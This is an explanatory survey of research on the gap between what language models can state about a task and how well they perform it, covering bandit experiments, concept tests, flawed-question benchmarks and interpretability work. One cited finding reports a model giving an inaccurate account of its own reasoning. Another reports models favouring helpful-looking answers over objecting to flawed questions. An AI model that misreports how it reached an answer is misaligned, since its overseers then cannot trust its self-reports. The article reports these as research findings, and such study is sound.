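# Does In-Context Instruction Following Close the Gap Between What Language Models Know and What They Do?

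## What does it mean for a language model to know a task and fail to do it?

The knowing-doing gap in language models is the shortfall between what a model shows it knows about a task and how well it carries out the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a model writes out a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to execute it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) credits two groups of researchers with observing the gap in 2024. Other papers call it a knowledge-action gap, a belief-action gap, or comprehension without competence. One candidate remedy is to give the model more exact instructions or train it to follow instructions more faithfully.

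### The terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one small chunk (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Base models can pick up a new task from a few examples, as Kumar (2026) notes of GPT-3 in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, but they do not follow arbitrary instructions. The usual solution is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses from many kinds of task.

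In-context instruction following means doing what a natural-language instruction in the prompt says, with no change to the model's weights. A demonstration is a worked input-output example placed in the prompt. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) notes that "write the fourth word of the following sentence" is a far more compact description of the task than a dozen sentences paired with their fourth words. An instruction can also explicitly forbid something, while examples can only hint that it is unwanted. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which gives it more computation than an immediate answer allows.

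Task execution means producing the correct output or action when asked to do the task. Task knowledge is harder to define because researchers attribute it to models on three different grounds.

One reason to say that a model knows a task it fails is that it can state the right method. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals digit by digit and correctly compared 9.90 with 9.11 as a teaching example, but did not apply the procedure reliably. Another reason is that the model can recognise whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, which it did correctly. The model then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but when asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not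 rhyme.

The remaining ground for saying that a model knows a task is that its internal states contain the needed information, whatever it writes. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from those states. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used one to pick out hazardous medical cases that the model's written answers often missed. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment. When the agents moved through simple grid worlds, the relevant information could often be read more reliably from their internal states than from their behaviour. The researchers add that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure. A probe may extract information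 that the model cannot use.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called knowledge. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and structured. Someone who believes that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can use the concept. The seven models they tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but still often failed to use them, which Mancoridis and colleagues call an illusion of understanding.

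Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think that goes too far, since the model did explain the rhyme scheme and did detect the error. On their account, separate mechanisms inside a model may support explaining, doing and checking, with little connection between them. They cite work on how Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates a sum near 92, another works out that the answer ends in 5, and together they yield 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, which is a sound method but not the one that produced the answer. Who is right about the word matters little for measuring the gap, provided that researchers state which kind of knowledge they found.

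### A sorting task and three ways to fail it

In an invented example, someone gives a model the words *lemon, bread, cherry, apple* and the instruction "sort these words by their last letter". When asked for the rule, the model correctly explains that the words should be in alphabetical order by their final letters. The right answer is *bread, apple, lemon, cherry* (ending in d, e, n, y), but the model writes *apple, bread, cherry, lemon*. When shown this list and asked whether it follows the rule, the model says no, because *bread* ends in d and should come before *apple*.

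The model stated the method and recognised the error, but failed to execute the method. Instead, it sorted by the first letter, which is how almost every sorted word list in its training data is arranged. We call this **task substitution** because the model carries out a different and more familiar task.

A model could also fail because it has no working procedure, which is a **missing method**. It might answer *lemon, apple, cherry, bread*, which follows no rule. Such a model could still recognise that a finished list is wrong, because it only has to find one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. To build a correct list, it needs a way to order all the words. Or the model could begin the right task and make a mistake partway through, which is an **execution slip**. For example, *bread, lemon, apple, cherry* has one word out of place. A list of forty words would give the model many more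 chances to slip than a list of four.

We can't always tell from the output which failure occurred. Suppose a model asked to sort words by their last letter writes *bread, apple, cherry, lemon*. It may have misjudged the order of n and y, or it may have started sorting by last letters and switched to first letters halfway through. Queloz and Beckmann make the more general point that a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the sound mechanism was absent, inactive, misapplied, outweighed by other mechanisms, or given too little computation.

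Research on agents has found similar failures. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's in environments including WebShop, a simulated online store. Agents were generally more likely to act when the page suggested an obvious next step than when a choice was still open. For example, once every visible option is selected, the page suggests a purchase, whether or not the product is what the user wanted. This looks like task substitution, with the cue on the page replacing the missing task. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the knowing-doing gap is "not one phenomenon" and traces it to different causes in different systems and situations. Some models don't put together the facts they have, some react to cues that have no bearing on the task, and some have trouble choosing which sub-goal to pursue next. Reacting to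 such cues is close to task substitution, but the other two causes fit the sorting example only loosely.

Task substitution is the clearest candidate of these for repair by better instruction following, almost by definition. The model acted on the first letter when the instruction specified the last, and a model that followed the instruction more faithfully would not have done so.

When a model lacks a method, the prompt can supply one. For sorting words by their last letter, for example, the prompt can list the steps: write the last letter beside each word, put the letters in order, then copy out the words. The model still has to follow the procedure, but much of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* describes such a case in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A model called JEV read the state of its surroundings almost perfectly, yet telling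 it the next sub-goal added 16 points, a gain that more facts could not have provided.

Instructions can do little to correct an execution slip, because the model is already attempting what it was told to do. Firmer wording does not make its comparison of two letters more accurate, for example. An instruction can help somewhat by asking for written intermediate steps, which give the model more computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions prompts that tell a model to track the values of variables carefully before each step, but describes them as cumbersome and error-prone. It points instead to an external interpreter that runs the algorithm the model has written.

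### Earlier work on people and on machines

Psychologists described the same split in people well before anyone looked for it in language models. Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues (2017), in *Following new task instructions*, present evidence for "a dissociation between knowing and doing". In the usual account, a person first builds a model of the task from the instruction and then implements it, which puts the rule into a form ready to guide action. Experiments suggest that people take the second step when they expect to perform the task, but mostly don't when they only need to recognise the instruction later.

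Young children can know a rule and still fail to follow it. *Structure and implementation of novel task rules*, by Verbruggen, McLaren and colleagues, describes a 1996 experiment by Zelazo, Frye and Rapus in which three-year-olds began with one simple rule and were then told to switch to another. They carried on with the old task, although they recalled the rules accurately when asked.

Adults, too, can state a rule and yet make no attempt to follow it, which *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* defines as goal neglect. John Duncan and colleagues studied it with a task in which pairs of characters flash past in quick succession. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises their explanation, which is that a person's working model of a task has limited capacity. As instructions grow more complex, some parts drop out or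 receive the wrong weight, even though the person can report all the instructions before and after the task. A capture error is a more everyday lapse, in which a more practised or more salient action replaces the intended one. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who opens a browser to pay a bill and ends up answering email.

Capture errors closely resemble task substitution, and goal neglect suggests that some parts of long instructions may get lost before they are acted on. But similar behaviour does not establish a common mechanism. People are also generally very good at following instructions. Kumar stresses that adults can often perform a new task correctly at the first attempt from instructions alone, and proposes that evolution gave them a bias towards following instructions, much as instruction tuning gives one to a model.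 This proposal comes from a position paper and has not yet been tested experimentally.

In 2020 Efrat and Levy gave written instructions to GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI, and it usually failed to follow them. Some tasks, such as writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, came from crowdsourcing sites, and others, such as writing the *n*th word of a sentence, were trivial. Efrat and Levy graded leniently, ignoring any irrelevant text after a valid answer and reporting the better result from two ways of generating text. On the three crowdsourcing tasks, between 0.2% and 4.2% of outputs were acceptable. GPT-2 listed all the nouns in a sentence correctly 9% of the time, and 3.5% when the instruction added a condition such as "that start with a vowel". It scored 2.0% on the *n*th-word task, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always answering "the".

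The errors are more informative than the scores. In 46% of the *n*th-word outputs, GPT-2 just repeated all or part of its input. Given a list of news highlights and told to write questions about them, it sometimes added more highlights, and 49% of its outputs on that task contained a kind of question that the instructions had forbidden. Much of this is clear task substitution, since GPT-2 had been trained only to continue text. It does not demonstrate a knowing-doing gap, however, because Efrat and Levy did not test whether GPT-2 could state the method or recognise a right answer. Not knowing the method would explain many of the failures equally well. They left open whether a larger model, or one trained on instructions, would do better, and instruction-tuned models soon did.

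### Three claims in one question

A model that follows instructions better may still depend on surface heuristics, which are rules tied to an obvious cue. Such rules usually give the right answer but fail when the cue doesn't match the task. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. The model did this reliably, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its verdict.

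To ask whether better instruction following closes the gap is therefore to ask about three things, any of which may hold without the others.

- **Correction:** instructions correct execution. A model that demonstrably knows a task performs it more often when it has a better instruction, or when training has made it more responsive to instructions.
- **Transfer:** the gains carry over to tasks that the training or the rewritten prompt did not cover.
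- **Displacement:** the model relies less on surface heuristics, so that its answers hold up when a familiar cue points the wrong way.

The sorting model would show correction without transfer if it learned to sort by the last letter whenever told to, but went back to first-letter order when told to sort "by the second letter". It would show transfer while still relying on a heuristic if it handled many new sorting instructions by reacting to single words in them, but failed on "do not sort by the last letter". It might also stop sorting by the first letter but make so many mistakes in the new order that its accuracy doesn't change, in which case it would have dropped the heuristic without narrowing the gap.

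The claims also need different evidence. A test of correction must first establish what the model knows, and a test of transfer must use tasks kept out of training. A test of displacement must use cases where the cue and the task lead to different answers. Finding a heuristic inside the model is not enough, because heuristics can be part of a sound procedure, as when Claude's rough estimate near 92 helped it reach 95.

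## How is the gap measured, and how much of it comes from the test?

A test of the knowing-doing gap needs two results from the same model, one showing whether it knows what to do and one showing whether it does it. Two common ways of combining these results can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

### The raw gap and the conditional execution rate

The raw gap is the knowledge rate minus the execution rate. If *K* is the share of cases in which the model shows that it knows what to do, and *E* is the share in which it does the task correctly, then

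raw gap = *K* − *E*

The conditional execution rate looks only at the cases in which the model showed knowledge. If *B* is the share of cases in which it both showed knowledge and did the task correctly, then

conditional execution rate = *B* / *K*

Suppose a model gets 100 lists to sort by last letter. It states the rule correctly for 80 of them and sorts 60 correctly, so the raw gap is 20 points. If all 60 correctly sorted lists are among the 80, the conditional execution rate is 60/80, or 75%. But the model may also have sorted correctly the 20 lists for which it misstated the rule, perhaps because alphabetical order by first letter happened to give the same result. Then it sorted only 40 of the 80 lists for which it stated the rule correctly, and the rate is 50%. The raw gap is 20 points either way, because each list sorted correctly without the rule offsets one sorted incorrectly with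 it.

Such mismatches can be common. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* describes a test on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples. One model attempted the puzzles, and another judged the first model's reasoning without regard to its final answer. In 38% of 480 attempts, reasoning judged sound led to a wrong answer or reasoning judged flawed led to a right one. The raw gap could still have been near zero, because the two kinds of mismatch offset each other.

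A different weakness of the conditional execution rate is that it depends on which cases the model knows. If these are mostly easy, the rate will look high. If training teaches a model to state the rule for harder lists as well, the rate may fall even though the model sorts more lists correctly than before. A fair comparison before and after a remedy therefore needs both the knowledge rate and the conditional rate.

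### A model that calculates the best choice and makes another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, cites 2024 observations of the gap by Paglieri and colleagues and by Ruoss and colleagues. They tested models in environments such as grid worlds and Atari games and, according to the paper, broadly attributed the models' poor results to an inability to act on what they knew. Schmied and colleagues then measured the gap in a much simpler setting, where they could calculate the right action at every step.

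The test was a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with different, unknown average payouts. A player who always picks the arm that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, but continuing to try every arm wastes turns on bad ones. In this version, the arms were coloured buttons and the model had 50 presses. Each prompt listed the buttons the model had pressed so far and the reward it got each time.

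The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, handles this trade-off by giving every arm a score and choosing the highest. A standard form of the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for buttons that the player has rarely tried.

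Suppose in ten presses the player has pressed red eight times, for an average reward of 0.5, and blue twice, for an average of 0.3. Red scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, so the rule selects blue despite its lower average. A green button that the player has never pressed would have an unlimited bonus, so the rule would select it first.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores, and act on them. The model did this for 50 presses on each of 64 bandits. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if the button to which it gave the highest score really had the highest score. They called a choice optimal if it was the button with the highest score overall, and greedy if it was the one with the highest score among the buttons already tried. In the example above, green is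 the optimal choice and blue is the greedy one. The results, as shares of all choices, were:

| Reasoning | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives two figures for how often the model chose greedily after correct reasoning, 64% in the introduction and 58% in a later section. Both appear in the 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The table's six cells add up to 100%, so its 58.1% is a share of all choices, including those that followed incorrect reasoning. The reasoning was correct for 90.3% of choices in the table (87% in the text), and dividing 58.1 by 90.3 gives the introduction's 64%. The same calculation gives 24% for optimal choices, slightly more than the 21% in the text.

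The conditional execution rate was therefore about 24%. The raw gap of 68 points leads to the same conclusion here because the model hardly ever made the optimal choice after incorrect reasoning.

This is good evidence of a real gap because the action was the easier half of the test. After calculating the scores, the model only had to name the button with the highest one. The prompt also told it to act on the scores, so it failed to follow an instruction it had just shown it could apply.

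As defined here, the greedy and optimal choices are the same once a player has tried every button, so a greedy choice is a mistake only while some button remains untried. Most of the model's errors came from staying with familiar buttons when it had calculated that a new one was better. This looks like task substitution, in which the model replaces the rule in the prompt with "press the best button so far".

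Other results in the paper support this. Without the instruction to use UCB, Gemma 2 27B tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten, and 45% when there were twenty. When the researchers made sure every button was tried once at the start, the model almost matched UCB's performance, according to the preprint, so it could choose well among options it had already seen.

### Did reinforcement learning narrow the gap?

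Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button. Training made reasoning and choices more likely when they earned high rewards. The researchers penalized responses that did not name a valid button. They trained the models on 512 bandits and tested them on others.

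Training lowered both models' regret, which is the total reward they lost by not always pressing the best button. The 2B model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried, fell at first but had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. Adding a bonus of 1 to the reward for pressing an untried button raised coverage from 50% to 70%.

The 2B model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, regardless of the button's reward. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, training cut the share of these choices from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained strong when there were many repetitions. The 27B model mostly avoided this even without training.

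These results don't directly establish the claim in the paper's abstract that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The table above compares reasoning with action for the untrained 27B model, but the main text has no such table for the 2B or 9B model before or after training. Lower regret could mean that a trained model acts on its reasoning more often or that the reasoning itself has improved. Greater coverage more strongly suggests a narrower gap, because staying with familiar buttons was the main way the 27B model failed to act on its reasoning. But a model may try more buttons without choosing the ones its own calculation favours.

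In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model to imitate records of UCB's actions, once with written reasoning and once without. Both versions achieved regret similar to UCB's. But the version without reasoning never stated what it was trying to do, so its gap could not be measured by comparing its stated knowledge with its actions.

Written reasoning mattered much more when the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched an untrained one that wrote out its reasoning. Raising the limit on reasoning from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Reinforcement learning also helped in noughts and crosses, where the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a win. But the model needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt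 to do this well.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

The bandit test measures knowledge and action in the same response. Most other tests measure them separately, which makes it harder to be sure that both halves test the same thing.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define and then apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. After defining a concept, each model had to say whether given examples were instances of it, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for the game theory questions, and behavioural scientists labelled the psychology examples, which were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

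The researchers report a "potemkin rate", the share of applications that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. When models had to write or edit examples, the rate averaged 0.40, so the conditional execution rate was 60%. When they had to judge examples, the rate was 0.55, but this figure isn't directly comparable because the researchers doubled the error rate. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so doubling makes 1 stand for chance performance. Before doubling, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

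The gap does not seem to result only from too lenient a test of knowledge. A single correct definition could be weak evidence of knowledge, since a model may have seen it many times in training. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct judgements of examples before they credited a model with knowledge, and performance on further examples improved only modestly.

Applying a concept may simply be more difficult than defining it, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A person can define a Shakespearean sonnet in a sentence, but writing one requires controlling metre and rhyme over fourteen lines. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that no human who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some failures are strange, but they don't establish how people would score on the whole test. In the terms of the sorting example, the 40% failure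 rate for writing probably includes missing methods and execution slips as well as task substitution.

In another of their experiments, a model wrote an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an instance of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had failed 39% of the writing tasks after defining the concepts correctly. The tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that DeepSeek-R1 often failed to recognise its mistakes. Its knowing-doing gap was large when knowing meant stating a definition, but much smaller when it meant recognising its own errors.

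Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers. Disagreement between answer and grade averaged about 31%. They argue that this is a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer has also misunderstood something. That is reasonable, but it isn't a lower bound on the knowing-doing gap, because a model that rejects its own correct answer has done the task correctly and misjudged the result.

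### Recognising a bad question and answering it anyway

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's knowledge by whether it can recognize that a question is flawed. Its dataset, FaultyScience, contains over 15,000 flawed science questions contributed by about 100 students. The test set has 1,000 questions that two annotators independently judged to be unsolvable or badly posed. One question, for example, describes a set of card decks with 543 club cards in total, from which Jake has taken 561 and then returned 111. GPT-4 answered 93 when asked how many clubs are in the deck, but when asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that Jake could not hold more club cards than there were.

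The researchers gave the same questions to four models in three ways. The plain prompt just asked for an answer. The second prompt added a hint, telling the model to say so if problems with the question prevented a valid answer. The third asked directly whether the question had such a problem and why. The models identified the flaw at these rates:

| Model | Plain prompt | With a hint | Asked directly |
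|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The raw gap between the plain prompt and the direct question is 84 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 53 points for GPT-4. These totals limit the conditional execution rate, because the overlap *B* can't be larger than *E* or smaller than *K* + *E* − 100%. If the direct question measures knowledge, the rate was between 6% and 11% for Qwen2.5-72B and between 26% and 40% for GPT-4. The hint, a short instruction, helped every model, but more than half of the flaws still went unmentioned.

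Ahn and colleagues also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model had recognised a flaw in the question when asked directly but ignored it when answering. In about 35% of the pairs, it went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. This is a familiar surface heuristic, in which numbers in a word problem are a cue to start calculating. In about 25% of the pairs, the model answered the part of the question that made sense, and in about 12% it seemed to favour a helpful-looking answer over an objection.

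The size of this gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, every question in the test set is flawed, so a model that objected to everything would score 100% when asked directly. Qwen2.5-72B's 95% therefore doesn't show how well it can tell flawed questions from sound ones. Second, the direct question suggests that something may be wrong, which could encourage objections.

It is also debatable whether every answer to a flawed question is a failure. One question asks how many swimming pools a giraffe could fill with the water it drinks in ten years, without giving the size of a pool. A model assumed a pool of 200,000 litres, stated the assumption and calculated the answer. The researchers list this response as an error, but many people would find it more useful than a refusal.

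Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own responses to both the plain prompt and the direct question. Each training response began with a marker showing whether the model was about to check the question or answer it, so the model learned to make this choice first. After training, it identified 67.8% of the flaws with the plain prompt, up from 10.8%, and its score on a test of hard science questions barely changed.

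A second version, trained on responses from GPT, gives some idea of how often such a model objects needlessly. By our sum of the researchers' categories, it gave a diagnosis instead of an answer to about 13% of 187 sound questions about causation, and to none of the 448 hard science questions. It had evidently not just learned to object to everything, although it identified only 42.7% of the flaws in FaultyScience.

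### How much does the format matter?

A model may also do worse on one half of a test because it struggles with how the question is asked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) offers a way to gauge the size of this effect. Its test has over 121,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in a single inflection, such as "many details remain to be worked out" and "many details remains to be worked out".

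Two methods measure each model's grasp of grammar. The direct method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, without asking it a question. The other method shows the model both sentences and asks which is correct, allowing only "1" or "2" as an answer. The gap is accuracy on the direct method, which serves as evidence of knowledge, minus accuracy on the question, which is the task.

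For Gemma 3 base models in the seven languages with the most text online, the gap was 0.473 at 1 billion parameters and 0.070 at 27 billion. The largest gap one would expect is 0.5, since guessing gives 50% accuracy on the question and the direct method can't exceed 100%. So the 1B model told the sentences apart almost perfectly by probability, but its answers to the question were little better than guesses.

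Chen and Jumelet treat the gap in base models as a baseline for the mismatch in format, because base models have not learned to answer questions in a chat. On this view, a small model can show a gap of 47 points mainly because the test uses an unfamiliar format. Training models to follow instructions and match human preferences reduces this problem but does not remove it. Versions of Gemma 3 with this training still had a gap of 0.228 at 1B parameters and 0.038 at 27B.

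That the gap shrinks as models grow is a reason to be wary of large gaps in small or old models, but it can't be used to correct other results. The grammar test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and Chen and Jumelet switched off extended reasoning in models that had it. Other model families also behaved differently. An instruction-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters still had an average gap of 0.219 across all 101 languages.

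For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the gap was negative, at −0.062, meaning that the trained model did better when asked than its probabilities suggested. The trained model was less accurate than the base version on both measures, but the drop was much larger on the direct method (from 85.6% to 76.1%) than on the question (from 84.4% to 82.3%), which reversed the gap. Some of the larger drop may come from the format, since the researchers measured the trained model's probabilities inside its chat template and the base model's on plain text.

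A small gap can also mean that a model has little knowledge. In the languages with the least text online, the gap for trained Gemma 3 models stayed near 0.04 at every size, because even the models' probabilities were not much better than chance. This is another reason to report the knowledge rate next to the gap.

The bandit result is less vulnerable to these problems than the other two. Gemma 2 27B calculated the scores and chose a button in the same response, and choosing was the simpler step. In FaultyScience, the question stays the same but the prompt changes, which may affect how readily a model objects as well as whether it uses what it knows. In the test by Mancoridis and colleagues, the definitions and applications differ in both format and difficulty, so it gives the weakest evidence of the three that a model had everything it needed to succeed.

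### Putting a price on bad decisions

In many real tasks, the right action depends on things that nobody can observe directly. If a shop runs out of stock, for example, the manager may have missed a rise in demand, or noticed it and ordered too little. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to separate such failures of inference from failures of action in recent models.

The model manages orders for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Running out of stock costs more than holding it. Six hidden factors, including demand, port conditions and a supplier's health, can cause problems. Each week the model sees noisy signs of these factors, such as waiting times for ships, and must write down its reasons before placing an order. A second language model then reads these reasons and records which problems the first one mentioned.

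Deb and Krishnan compare the cost of each run with two other costs. One comes from a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level every week and ignores all the signs of trouble. The other comes from a reference agent that sees exactly what the model sees. This agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for each hidden factor, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the action that is cheapest across them. The skill score is

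skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference agent)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference agent. In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference agent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 out of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26.

The reference agent sees only what the model sees. In an earlier test, RetailBench, the reference could also read hidden information, so a model's shortfall might have come from acting badly on what it knew or from lacking that information.

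Deb and Krishnan tested four models in July 2026, each on the same 50 simulated histories:

| Model | Hidden problems mentioned | Average skill | Cheaper than the simple rule | Diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |

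All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 detected the problems slightly faster than the other two models, but did worse on average than a rule that ignored the problems.

The last column shows what Deb and Krishnan call the knowing-doing rate, which is how often a model still ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly identified a problem. When a disruption lasted many weeks, the rate was between 34% and 43% for every model. But the rate is a poor measure of the gap on its own. Shortages were less common in the weeks when models missed a problem, at 11% to 19%, probably because the most serious problems are also the easiest to notice. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And a model can avoid shortages by spending far too much, as the two weakest models seem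 to have done.

Individual runs show both kinds of mistake. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested and cut its sea orders, but it kept counting 104 units stuck in transit as usable stock and spent four weeks with empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, even though demand was about 20 units a week and 117 were already on the way. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the histories with a freight price spike, it never fixed its freight rates, although it mentioned the spikes in its reasoning.

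Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in action, and the similar detection rates and very different costs support this. But the test doesn't fully separate inference from action, because mentioning that a port is congested is easier than estimating how long the congestion will last. The reference agent is given the true probabilities that govern its length, while the models get only a description in words. If a model names the right problem but misjudges how long it will last, its inference error is scored as a bad action. Each model was also run only once per history, so the averages are more reliable than any one score.

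The prompt in these tests explained the rules and costs but gave no advice on strategy. Deb and Krishnan propose testing prompts that tell a model to track its beliefs from week to week, which would show whether instructions can recover some of the lost money.

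## What happens inside a model that knows but does not act?

Gemma 2 27B often calculated that it should press a new button but then pressed a familiar one. To explain failures like this, researchers examine how an instruction changes a model's internal states and where that change stops affecting the output.

### How an instruction sets the task

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state to another's, and feed-forward networks then transform each state separately. The final hidden state of the last token determines what the model predicts next.

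Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", followed by "penguin". In the usual account, the model first combines the words of the instruction into a representation of the task. Attention heads carry this representation to the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin. Later layers apply it to "penguin" and produce "no". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes the model forming a representation of the task and then applying it to the query, but for prompts with demonstrations.

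On this account, a model might represent the wrong task, which would lead to task substitution. It might also represent the right task but fail to carry it out, either because the representation has too little influence on the later layers or because those layers have no working method for the task.

### Function vectors

Some of the best evidence for task representations comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts containing pairs of words that demonstrated a task. For antonyms, these would be pairs such as *hot* and *cold*. They then extracted a "function vector" for each task as follows:

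1. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and averaged it over many prompts for the same task.
2. They shuffled the answers, so that *hot* might appear with *small*. The prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and the model was less likely to answer correctly.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt but replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, then measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal states from one run into another to test what they cause.
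4. They repeated this for every head and kept the heads with the largest average effect across all tasks. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
5. They added together the average outputs of these heads on the task.

The function vector for task *t* is therefore

*v*(*t*) = sum of the selected heads' average outputs on task *t*

Todd and colleagues then gave the model a single word, with no instruction or demonstrations, and added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only words that the model got right when it had ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

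The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym, but did so 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector.

The same function vector works for many different words, so it can't simply contain the answer. It also has much less effect when researchers add it in the late layers, which suggests that those layers normally find the answer. A function vector can therefore start a procedure the model already has, but there is no sign that it can add one the model lacks.

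These results come from simple tasks, mostly with answers of a word or two, and the method works better on some models than others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors had not yet made Gemma 3 models perform a task without a prompt. In models where they worked, the effective vectors came mainly from the colon just before the answer.

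### Do instructions and demonstrations produce the same task?

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method to written instructions. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that gave no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task. They tested about 50 simple tasks, mainly on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. With no instruction in the prompt, the instruction vectors raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%.

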